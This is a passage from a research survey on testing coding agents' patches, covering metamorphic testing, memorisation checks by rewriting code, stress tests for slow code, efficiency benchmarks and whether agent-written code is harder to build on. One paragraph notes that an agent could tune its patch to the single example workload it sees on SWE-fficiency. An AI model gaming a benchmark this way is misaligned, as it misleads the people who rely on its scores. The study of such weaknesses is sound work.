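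*LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (Akhond and Uddin, 2025) tested whether models can apply relations that someone else has chosen. Its system, CodeMetaAgent, gave four models existing tests and five kinds of change to make, such as swapping two inputs or reordering a list. It then ran each new test on a correct solution to check the expected output.

The best model, Qwen3-Coder, produced correct tests 85% of the time on one set of short Python problems and 93% on another. The weakest, Mistral Large, scored about 76% on both. The metamorphic relations helped only a little, since scores were just 1 to 6 percentage points lower when the models wrote tests from the problem description alone.

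Even for the best model, then, 7% to 15% of the tests would have rejected a correct program. The researchers could identify those tests by running them on a correct solution, but a reviewer of a new patch doesn't have one. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model can tell which relations apply to a program. For example, swapping two inputs doesn't change the result of addition but can change the result of subtraction.

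Xu and colleagues had models invent the relations as well. Their tool, MR-Coupler, takes one method of a Java class and looks for others that may be related to it because they have similar names and data types, call the same code or use the same stored data. It shows each pair, such as the encryption and decryption functions, to a language model and asks for a test that relates the two.

MR-Coupler then tries each relation on about ten more inputs, both on the current code and on mutants of it. A true relation should hold at least as often on the current code as on a mutant. One model generated the relation that encrypting a message with the default alphabet gives the same result as encrypting it with an alphabet chosen by the user. This relation held for only 20% of the inputs on the current code but for all of them on a mutant that ignored the user's choice, so MR-Coupler discarded it.

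With its best model, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode, MR-Coupler produced at least one valid test for 98 of 100 methods. Two people then read one test for each method. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and could not decide about the other 3. Some of the incorrect tests used relations that fail for unusual inputs.

MR-Coupler also detected 22 of 50 real bugs, while the same model without it detected 7. People had already written metamorphic tests that exposed all 50 bugs, so a suitable relation was known to exist for each. The detection rate would probably be lower for an ordinary sample of bugs.

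Filtering the relations can cause the system to miss bugs. Without the comparison against mutants, it detected 24 bugs instead of 22, but the share of runnable tests that failed on code the researchers presumed correct rose from 5.5% to 9.4%. A test that exposes a real bug may fail on both the current code and the mutants, which makes a true relation look false. Meta's hardening tests have a similar weakness, since Meta's system keeps only those that pass on the current code.

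Another option is to keep the failing tests and have a model investigate each failure. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) introduced an agent that reads Python code, writes properties for it, runs the tests and decides which failures are real bugs. Naziri and colleagues write that it reported 984 likely bugs in 100 Python packages. Its developers reviewed 50 of the reports that a model had ranked higher and judged 28 correct.

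Naziri and colleagues gave newer models the same job on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. About 41% of the resulting tests compared an output with that of another run or another implementation. The team filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest. Very few of the answered reports were therefore false alarms, but the agent had already screened out failures it classified as spurious.

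### Agents' patches in real repositories

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that uses metamorphic relations to check agents' patches in real repositories. Several of the wrong patches from SWE-bench suggest that it could work:

- Trae changed how Django's `escape()` encodes text but not how `urlize()` decodes it. A round trip through both would probably have failed.
- An agent's patch to seaborn stopped with an error when a single x value was missing. A row with a missing value should not affect the fitted curve, so adding one to complete data would have exposed the fault.
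- CodeStory's SymPy patch accepted imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. Switching evaluation off should not change which coordinates the program allows.

These relations are easy to find once someone knows what is wrong, but an agent or reviewer would have to think of them beforehand, along with many others that reveal no bugs.

Akhond and Uddin did use tasks from real repositories, but they applied their metamorphic relations to the issue text. Restating each issue in several equivalent ways raised the number of SWE-bench Lite tasks that GPT-OSS resolved from 69 to 90 out of 300. This method may produce better patches, but it does not test them.

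The closest work is by Shukla and colleagues, who tested 25 complete applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. They compared properties that Claude Opus 5 chose after reading only the code with properties it had to write down from the requirements before looking at the code. Only some of the properties were metamorphic relations.

The agent that started from the requirements wrote 566 tests and found 126 likely bugs, while the agent that read only the code wrote 1,384 tests and found 113. Only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs were found by both agents. The first agent found more bugs in how the application carried out its documented tasks, and the second found more in how it handled malformed or extreme inputs. Claude Opus 5 also decided which failures counted as bugs, without knowing which method had produced them, and people checked only 25 of its decisions.

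The small overlap makes sense because a property inferred from faulty code may simply describe the fault, as with the tests that models wrote from buggy Java code. Someone checking a patch can reduce this risk by deriving relations from the issue and the documentation before reading the patch.

### Rewriting buggy code to test the model

Researchers also use metamorphic relations to test the models that write patches. The input is a buggy program, and the follow-up input is a rewritten copy that behaves identically, bug included. A model that can repair the original should also be able to repair the copy. Asgari, De Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 studies that rewrote code without changing its behavior, for example by turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, to see whether a model's answers stayed the same.

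*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, April 2026) uses this method to investigate whether models repair well-known bugs partly from memory. Seven models tried to repair buggy Java functions from Defects4J, whose bugs are older than the models. Each model made ten attempts at every original function and ten at a rewritten copy with, for example, new variable names or swapped branches. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least one plausible patch, meaning one that passed all the tests.

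| Model | Original code | Rewritten code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |

The difference was much larger in some individual results. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed one bug in all ten attempts on the original code and in none of the ten on the rewritten copy.

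The averages probably overstate the effect, especially for the weaker models. The researchers included only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in its original ten attempts, and used those same attempts to calculate its original success rate. Some of those successes were luck, so ten more attempts on the unchanged code would probably have succeeded less often too. StarCoder2 averaged fewer than two successes in ten on the included bugs, so luck could explain a large part of its drop, but much less of Claude's.

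To look for signs of memorisation, De Koning and colleagues measured how predictable the code was to the models. A language model assigns a probability p to each token, or piece of text, given the tokens before it. The researchers used the negative log-likelihood, −log p, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability, as it would if the text had appeared in its training data. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, so they could do this only for the four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

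For all four models, rewriting the code reduced performance most on the code that was most familiar to the model. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, the correlation between familiarity and lost performance was weak to moderate, ranging from 0.17 for Llama to 0.40 for StarCoder2, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The StarCoder2 correlation was not statistically significant. For three of the models, the loss also increased again on the least familiar code. Code can also be predictable because it is conventional, even if the model has never seen it.

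GitBug-Java provides separate evidence because its bugs are newer. They date from 2023, shortly before the training data of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ended, so these models had less opportunity to memorise the fixes. Rewriting the code made almost no difference to the results for Claude or GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini's score fell by 8.7 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The pattern fits memorisation, although the three comparisons rest on only 37, 17 and 15 bugs.

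Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found something similar with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug. They kept a reordered or rewritten repository only if its pass-to-pass tests still passed and its fail-to-pass tests still failed. With all the changes combined, the resolve rates of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop. On one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch as before but took 217 actions instead of 37.

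The new names may be less helpful than the old ones. For example, the system could rename Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database results, to `LedgerSuite`. To check whether the changes made tasks harder in general, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It resolved 17.3% both with and without the changes. That is only about 19 tasks, so the test could have missed a modest drop, but the result suggests that familiarity matters.

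An agent that knows Django well from training will be more useful to anyone working on Django, even if it has never seen the fix for a particular issue, so familiarity is not always cheating. The advantage disappears in a company's private code, so a resolve rate from a famous repository may be too optimistic there. Familiarity doesn't make the patches themselves worse. If a model has memorised the developers' fix, its patch should hold up as well as theirs did.

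## Larger inputs: does the change still work at scale?

The shop's only test uses the list [7, 7, 9]. Version B compares each order with every order it has kept, which takes two comparisons on this list, while Version C makes three set lookups. Both finish in microseconds, so the test does not reveal that Version B would take over an hour on a million orders.

Tests with small inputs let developers work out the expected results by hand and keep the suite quick enough to run many times a day. Property-based testing tools such as Hypothesis also generate mostly short lists by default. A patch can therefore pass a large suite without handling more than a few dozen items.

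### What breaks as inputs grow

| What fails | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Version B compares every pair of orders. | Comparisons |
| Memory | A program stores a result for every pair of orders, or about 500 billion results for a million orders. | Peak memory |
| Recursion depth | A function calls itself once per order, but Python by default allows only about 1,000 nested calls. | Deepest nesting |
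| Numeric overflow | A sum exceeds the largest number its data type can hold. | Largest intermediate value |
| Database queries | A page fetches 100 orders with one query and then each customer with another, making 101 queries. | Queries |
| Time limits | A web server abandons any request that takes more than 30 seconds. | Time at the largest expected size |

Running time, memory use and the number of queries usually grow gradually with input size, so measurements at moderate sizes can predict problems at larger ones. Failures from overflow and recursion limits happen without warning, because the program works correctly until the input passes a threshold.

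*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes an overflow in the binary search that Bloch wrote for Java's standard library. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Bloch's code calculated the midpoint as `(low + high) / 2`. A Java `int` cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion, so a larger sum becomes a negative number and the program stops with an error. This can happen only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, and the fault went unreported for about nine years.

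Measuring a search on 1,000 elements and then on 2,000 would not have revealed the problem. A tester who suspected it could have called the midpoint calculation directly with two large positions, without building a huge array. Bloch's corrected version, `low + ((high - low) / 2)`, never computes the large sum.

### Doubling the input

For costs that grow gradually, a tester can run the program on n items, run it again on 2n, and compare. Suppose the cost T roughly follows a power law, T(n) ≈ a × nᵏ, where a is a constant and k is the growth exponent. Then

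T(2n) / T(n) ≈ a(2n)ᵏ / anᵏ = 2ᵏ

so k ≈ log₂(T(2n) / T(n))

If running time is a × nᵏ for an input of n items, doubling the input doubles the time when k is 1, quadruples it when k is 2, and multiplies it by eight when k is 3. In an example from Taylor University's *Analysis of Algorithms*, doubling the input raises the time from 0.8 to 6.4 seconds, so k is 3. A run on 8,000 items takes 51.1 seconds, so a is about 10⁻¹⁰. The predicted time for 16,000 items is therefore nearly seven minutes.

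When all the ids are different, Version B makes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 orders and 1,999,000 for 2,000. The ratio is 4.002, so the exponent k is about 2. A million orders is 1,000 times as many as 1,000, so Version B should make about 1,000², or a million, times as many comparisons. That is about 5 × 10¹¹, which would take about 83 minutes at 10⁸ comparisons a second. Version C makes 1,000 lookups for 1,000 orders and 2,000 for 2,000, so its exponent is 1, and a million orders need only a million lookups.

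The method can't identify logarithmic factors, according to Taylor University's notes. An efficient sorting algorithm, whose running time is proportional to n log n, has a measured exponent k of about 1.14 between 1,000 and 2,000 items and 1.07 between one and two million. A tester should keep doubling the input until k settles, because at small sizes the time spent on minor steps can hide how the main one grows.

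Counting operations gives a steadier estimate than timing the program. Suppose the shop's program takes 100 milliseconds to start. At 10⁸ comparisons a second, Version B adds 5 milliseconds for 1,000 orders and 20 milliseconds for 2,000. The total rises from 105 to 120 milliseconds, which gives an exponent of only 0.2. Times also vary between runs because other programs are using the processor, whereas the number of comparisons for a given list is always the same.

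The tester has to count an operation that dominates the running time, as Princeton University's *Analysis of Algorithms Study Guide* recommends. Counting how often Version B adds an order to its result, for example, would give an exponent of 1 and miss the problem. A count also leaves out time spent waiting for a database or memory, so it is still worth timing the program at the largest size that matters.

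### Which inputs, and how large?

The arrangement of the data can matter as much as the amount. According to Princeton University's *Analysis of Algorithms*, insertion sort, a simple sorting method, needs about N²/2 comparisons for N items in descending order, N²/4 for items in random order and N for items already sorted. A tester who tried only sorted lists would wrongly conclude that the number of comparisons always grows in proportion to the input.

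A test can also miss the problem in Version B if it produces a million orders the easiest way, by copying the existing test data. [7, 7, 9] contains only two different ids, so Version B would never keep more than two orders and would need at most two comparisons for each new one. It would finish quickly, with an exponent of 1. The test needs orders with different ids to reveal the problem.

The test's input size should come from real usage, since an arbitrarily large test would reject code that is fast enough for its purpose. Suppose the shop takes 100 orders a day and passes the function a full year's orders, 36,500, to produce an annual report. If the report may take ten minutes, Version B can make 6 × 10¹⁰ comparisons in that time, enough for about 346,000 orders. If sales double every year, the report will exceed the time limit in a little over three years. For code meant to last five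 years, the test should use about 1.2 million orders (36,500 × 2⁵).

The time allowed depends on who is waiting. If the same function ran while a customer waited for a web page that had to appear within a second, Version B could handle only about 14,000 orders, so it would already be too slow for the full year's list.

### Generating stress inputs

A language model can't easily write out a list of 100,000 numbers, but it can write a short program that generates one. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used this approach to create tests for 26,600 programming-contest problems. GPT-4o produced inputs in four ways:

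- It wrote small inputs directly, modelled on the examples in the problem.
- It wrote a program that generates random inputs across the full range of sizes and values the problem allows.
- For problems with distinct kinds of answer, such as "Yes" and "No", it instead wrote a separate generator for each kind.
- It described flawed or slow solutions, worked out what would defeat them, and wrote generators for those cases.

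Another generated program discarded invalid inputs. The researchers took the expected outputs from up to eight human solutions and kept a problem's tests only if two of the solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

Large inputs alone sometimes failed to expose slow code. In one problem, a player stands on a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights and can keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the most moves possible. A model's program simulated the walk from every square separately. With random heights, each walk ended after a move or two, so the program passed even the large random tests. When the heights fell steadily, every walk continued to the end of the row, which required about five billion moves in total, and the program ran out of time.

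The table shows how the tests performed on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

| Inputs used | Passing programs that were correct | Correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| With large generated inputs added | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| With inputs aimed at weak solutions added | 79.2% | 91.7% |

For GPT-4o's programs, the first column rose less, from 80.9% to 93.2%. Some of the improvement came from larger inputs exposing wrong answers rather than slow code. But slowness was a common reason for failure, accounting for 30.0% of the incorrect programs from the three models tested, compared with 14.9% of the incorrect human ones. This comparison is rough because the human programs were written for a different selection of problems and the models are now old.

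All these tests rely on existing correct solutions, which a new task may not have. He and colleagues also tried a version without them. A model writes a deliberately simple, slow solution, which supplies the expected outputs for ten small inputs that check correctness. The model then writes one input of the maximum size, and a program passes that test if it produces any output within the time limit. This last test checks only speed, so it doesn't need a known correct answer.

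One of the problems is to find the most expensive combination of a main dish and a side dish when some pairs are not available. Tests from AceCoder, an earlier method in which the model writes inputs and outputs together, had at most 5 main dishes and 5 side dishes. A program that tried every pair passed them all. The new method's largest test had 100,000 of each, or ten billion pairs. Across 165 problems, AceCoder's tests accepted 32.5% of the wrong programs and the new tests accepted 17.7%, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

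Time limits can still cause tests to reject correct programs. On a problem about paths in a road network, the main version of HardTestGen rejected all three slow programs, but the time limit was so tight that it also rejected the one correct program.

### Making the tests harder in rounds

*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searched for demanding inputs by trial and error. It studied translation between C++, Java and Python, where a model can preserve a program's results but lose its efficiency. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote nine input generators, and the researchers ran each one three times. They discarded any input on which the reference programs in the three languages crashed or disagreed, then kept the five inputs that took the most time and five others that used the most memory. Next, they showed GPT-4o the two most effective generators with their measurements and asked for generators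 that would produce more demanding inputs. They repeated this for up to five rounds, stopping early if a round produced nothing more demanding.

The resulting tests took 8.9 times as long as the original ones on average and used 3.4 times as much memory. One task was to translate an efficient greatest common divisor function from C++ to Python. Translations by CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini both took 0.02 seconds on the original tests. On two numbers just above 2.1 billion, CodeLlama's took 11.20 seconds and GPT-4o-mini's still took 0.02. CodeLlama's was slower because it had moved a work-saving step out of the loop. The larger input was still only two numbers, so a test that varied only the length of a list would not have found the problem.

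Gong and colleagues found that, across 28 models, 23.5% of the correct translations took more than twice as much time or memory as the best translation of the same program. This probably overstates how common the problem is, because they kept only tasks on which correct translations differed noticeably in efficiency.

For many of the slow translations, the relative slowdown would not grow with the size of the input. The researchers classified 327 inefficient cases. About two thirds involved a poor choice of data structure or library function, and the median slowdown for these was 2.1 times. Only 3.4% used a different algorithm with a worse growth rate, although other categories include some choices that scale badly too, such as reversing a string by adding one character at a time. Algorithmic problems were the most severe, with an average slowdown of 372 times but a median of 3.2.

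### Efficiency benchmarks with tiny tests

Tests written to measure speed can also be too small. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, re-examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task comes with a standard solution and one that is supposed to be faster. The researchers ran each solution 30 times on the benchmark's own tests and checked whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11%.

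They then read the code for 308 of the other tasks. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the standard one. The remaining 209 had a change that should have helped on larger inputs. In one task, the program has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution checks every group of three, while the faster one uses a set and considers only pairs. But the longest list in the tests has six numbers, which form just 20 groups of three.

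Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks that had shown no significant difference. Tests from DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed an improvement in 24.01% of these tasks, and tests from GPT-4o in 25.43%. About two thirds of the tasks examined by hand contained a plausible improvement, so the new tests probably missed most of the real improvements.

Generated tests can also be wrong. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated faulty tests for 122 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems. Some required the results in a particular order when any order was acceptable, some had the wrong expected value, and some were empty. The researchers could repair them because each problem had a human solution to check against.

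### Optimisation on request

Three recent benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, test how well an agent can speed up working code in whole repositories by comparing its result with an expert's improvement. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the reference patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The table shows how many patches met the benchmark's own standard for an improvement in every run.

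| Benchmark | Tasks | Improvement held up in every run | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf measures speed with the projects' existing unit tests, which probably explains why its reference patches seem to make so little difference. The other two use workloads designed to measure performance.

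Agents did well on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches held up. On 384 of them, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference patch's speed. On 449, at least one was faster than the original code. These figures count the best of ten submissions, so a single agent would do worse.

GSO and SWE-fficiency both give the agent a script with an example workload. According to *PerfAgent* (2026), GSO also has hidden tests but SWE-fficiency does not, so an agent working on SWE-fficiency could tune its patch to the one workload it has seen. *SWE-Opt* (2026) introduced a benchmark that systematically varies the workload's parameters and measures memory as well as time. This is closer to the doubling method, though the agent still knows that speed is the goal.

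An agent can make a program slower even when its task is to speed it up. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to repair deliberately slowed systems. One agent's patch passed both of the benchmark's pass-or-fail checks but increased average response time by 39.7%, from 4,261 to 5,952 milliseconds. The patch scored zero because the benchmark also measured speed, which tests for ordinary bug fixes rarely do.

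The relevant failure is a patch written for some other purpose that makes the program slow without anyone noticing. An agent that fails to optimise a program usually leaves it as slow as before, which isn't a latent defect in the patch.

### Accidental slowness in agents' patches

The most direct evidence comes from *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max fix ordinary issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, a collection of newer issues, without asking for fast code. For 262 tasks, at least two different patches passed the tests, counting the developers' own. The researchers ran each task's fail-to-pass test thousands of times with each patch and recorded the running time and the number of processor instructions.

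The patches differed significantly in instruction count on 110 tasks (42%) and in running time on 91 (35%). Most of the differences were tiny. The median spread between patches for the same task was 0.21% for instruction count and 0.59% for running time.

The agents' patches generally ran about as fast as the developers'. On the 211 tasks that all four models solved, average running times ranged from 1.0% below the developers' for DeepSeek and GPT to 0.7% above for Qwen. Claude solved the most tasks overall, but its patches were on average slightly slower than those from GPT and DeepSeek.

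A few patches were much slower. One issue concerned a function in Astropy that checks whether an installed package is recent enough. The developers had recently stopped using a large library called `pkg_resources` there, which cut the time to load Astropy from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. That change had introduced a bug, which the developers and DeepSeek both fixed without bringing the library back. GPT and Qwen brought it back, and their patches took 9.15 seconds on the repeated test, compared with 3.97 for the developers' version. Claude used the library only when the lighter method failed, and its patch took 5.49 seconds. All of the patches passed the benchmark's tests.

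These results are weak evidence of how patches perform on larger inputs. The fail-to-pass tests use small, fixed inputs, and a typical test ran in less than a millisecond, so a patch like Version B could look as fast as one like Version C. Peng and colleagues also left out tests that read files or use a network or database, because those operations make timings unreliable. That removed many of the tasks in which an agent might have added repeated database queries.

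Research on agents' pull requests has concentrated on those meant to improve performance. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and a larger share of the human ones, and the pull requests rarely quantified trade-offs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,262 performance problems that agents set out to fix in 582 repositories. Neither sample was chosen to find slowdowns that agents cause while doing other work, and no published study seems to have measured how often agents' patches fail as real workloads grow.

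## Later edits: is agent-written code harder to build on?

If an agent removes the sort from the shop's calling code, the program still works with Version C, but with Version A it starts to let repeated orders through. The edit is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting code.

Researchers can use the same comparison to find out whether agents' code is harder to build on than people's. They give an agent the same task twice, starting once from code that developers wrote and once from code that an agent wrote, and run the same tests on both results. Following an agent through a series of tasks isn't enough, since it may fail a later task only because that task is harder.

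Two groups published comparisons of this kind in 2026. In both, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from an agent's code. But the groups disagree about whether this still happens when that code has passed all its tests, which is the case that matters most for latent defects.

### CodeThread: one task split into two

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, introduced CodeThread, a method for turning one benchmark task into two steps:

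1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the issue concerns, leaving their names and parameters. A language model describes what the deleted code did, and an agent rewrites the functions from that description.
2. The agent then tries to resolve the original issue in the repository that contains its rewritten functions.

For comparison, the agent also tries to resolve the issue starting from the developers' code, as it would in the ordinary benchmark.

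The researchers kept a rewritten version only if it passed every pass-to-pass test and still failed the fail-to-pass tests. So, judged by the existing tests, the two starting points behaved the same and neither had already resolved the issue.

The 1,377 source tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual (from which the researchers used tasks in seven programming languages) and FeatBench (which asks for new features). After the first step, between 186 and 233 of the 441 suitable SWE-bench Verified tasks remained, depending on the model. Across the four benchmarks, only 406 tasks remained for all four models.

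The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's resolve rate when the model started from agent code instead of the developers' code. The task counts, except FeatBench's, are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
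| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Claude's gain on FeatBench and every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual are only one task each, so they mean very little. The totals across all 406 tasks are more informative. GPT-5 resolved 187 whether it started from the developers' code or from agent code. Claude resolved 216 from the developers' code and 191 from agent code, MiniMax 217 and 192, and GLM 212 and 173. The average drop was smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1 points, and largest for refactoring, at 8.2.

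Counting tasks that only some of the models completed, agents succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other in 454 cases. In 64.3% of those cases, they succeeded from the human code. Across roughly 2,500 pairs, that is about 130 more successes from the human code, or an average success rate about 5 percentage points lower from the agent-written code. Each model tried each task only once from each starting point, so luck decided some of these cases, but luck alone would have split them about evenly.

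The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of a result, to see what distinguished the two kinds of outcome. They included four static metrics, which are computed without running the code. Two measure how much the code branches and two measure its size. None of these metrics, computed on the rewritten functions, helped predict which starting point would succeed.

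A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function validates its input or handles errors. When it had, the odds that the human code was the better starting point were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The odds were also higher when the agent's second patch was longer on agent code than on human code, and when the task was easy for other models. Together, the features explained only a small part of the variation. A language model labelled the changes in validation and error handling, but a person agreed with 48 of 50 labels, and a second model's labels gave a similar result.

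In one case, a Go program tracked heartbeats, the regular signals that show something is still running. The developers' function stored the latest heartbeat when there was no error. The agent's version returned without storing it, so a later test received an empty date. In another case, a Python function was supposed to reject a call with two lists, but the agent's version accepted it. The agent's second patch changed a different function but not this one, so a test that expected the rejection failed.

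Both functions already behaved differently from the original, which the existing tests had missed, but neither was hard to understand or modify. At least some of the gap therefore comes from ordinary untested errors, like the one in CodeStory's SymPy patch. Patel and colleagues also had a model examine 262 cases in which the human code was the better starting point and the agent's rewrite differed in more than style. The model classified the test failure as directly caused by that difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and as unrelated to it in 195, so most of the gap has no known cause.

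### SWE-Maintain: earlier tests that already fail

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used real sequences of changes instead of deleting code. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories, each made up of three changes from a project's history in their original order.

An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' patches for the earlier steps and once starting from its own. Each attempt is a fresh session, and the agent never sees the tests used to grade its work. The researchers checked that the developers' patches pass all earlier tests at every step, except where a later change deliberately replaced the tested behaviour. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's own changes must have caused the failure.

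Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own history, and this held for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap was 4.0 points at the second step and 7.2 at the third. At the first step, where both runs start from identical code, the agent-history runs did 1.8 points better, so chance differences between runs don't explain the later drop.

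When the researchers also required all earlier tests to pass, the success rate was 33.6% with the developers' history but 19.6% with the agent's own.

This difference could have two causes. One is inherited test failures, where tests from earlier tasks already fail in the code the next task starts from. The other is code debt, where the code passes its tests but is harder to build on, for example because it is badly organised or touches more files than it needs to. To separate them, Pan and colleagues split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed the earlier tests. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the developers' history to the agent's, with 95% intervals.

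| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes earlier tests and hasn't already solved the next task | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

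About two thirds of the later tasks began with inherited failures, and only 1.9% of those ended with every test passing. Much of the 21.9-point gap follows from the definition, because an inherited failure counts against the agent unless the agent happens to fix it. But agents were also 7.6 points less likely to solve the new task itself.

One example comes from `python_unidiff`, a library that reads lists of code changes. An agent had to add a way to read them from a string. It split the string into lines, which removed the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. Its next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

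Agents' code had no measurable disadvantage as a starting point once it passed the earlier tests. The 2.7-point gain doesn't show that it is a better foundation, since the interval includes zero and identical starting code had already produced a 1.8-point difference.

The 14.0-point gap comes from agents working with very little supervision. They solved only about 43% of the first tasks, and they weren't told which hidden tests they had failed. In an ordinary project, developers usually add new tests along with the patch, and a maintainer is unlikely to merge a patch that fails them. The last two rows of the table are more relevant to agents' patches that a team has tested and merged.

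### Does code that passes its tests have a hidden cost?

CodeThread's rewritten functions had all passed the existing tests, yet agents did about 5 points worse when they built on them. SWE-Maintain found no such drop, but its figure of +2.7 points counts a success only if the earlier tests still pass. On the new task alone, its result was −1.1 points, with an interval that includes drops of up to 3.8 points. CodeThread's average has a margin of error of at least 1.7 points in each direction, so a true drop of a little under 4 points would be just about compatible with both results.

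Differences between the models could account for the rest. SWE-Maintain tested only two models, both newer than CodeThread's, and newer models may write code that is easier to extend. But CodeThread's results also varied widely by model, from no overall drop for GPT-5 to a drop of almost 10 points for GLM 4.7. The two models in SWE-Maintain may just happen to resemble GPT-5. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

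The tasks also differ in how much the next change involves the agent's code. In CodeThread, the follow-up issue always concerns functions the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the later tasks change a file that the developers had also changed earlier in the episode, and 55 of the 200 have no functional connection to the earlier changes. The developers' patches are also small, with a median of 17 lines. If agent code causes trouble only for someone who has to edit it, SWE-Maintain would understate the effect.

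CodeThread's method may also be unfair to the agents. They had to restore a function from a description written by a model, which could leave out details of how the original behaved. A person working from the same description might have made the same mistakes. Patel and colleagues also discarded every rewrite that had already resolved the next issue, which may have removed some of the agents' best code. They acknowledge that this could bias the selection, but say most rewrites passed that part of the filter.

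"Passing the tests" also means different things in the two experiments. CodeThread used each project's existing tests, which may barely exercise the deleted functions. In SWE-Maintain, every change has tests for the requested behaviour. Those tests would probably catch more silent changes in error handling, and code with those changes would count as an inherited failure instead of as passing.

Memorisation could favour the human code in both experiments, since the developers' version may have been in a model's training data. The experiments with altered SWE-bench repositories showed that renaming and rearranging familiar code lowers resolve rates, and an agent's rewrite makes code less familiar in a similar way. But CodeThread's largest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, not the older and better-known SWE-bench Verified, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. SWE-Maintain's repositories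 are mostly small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and models may have memorised less of their code.

Single runs matter less. Both groups ran each task once from each starting point, which makes individual results unreliable but shouldn't favour either side.

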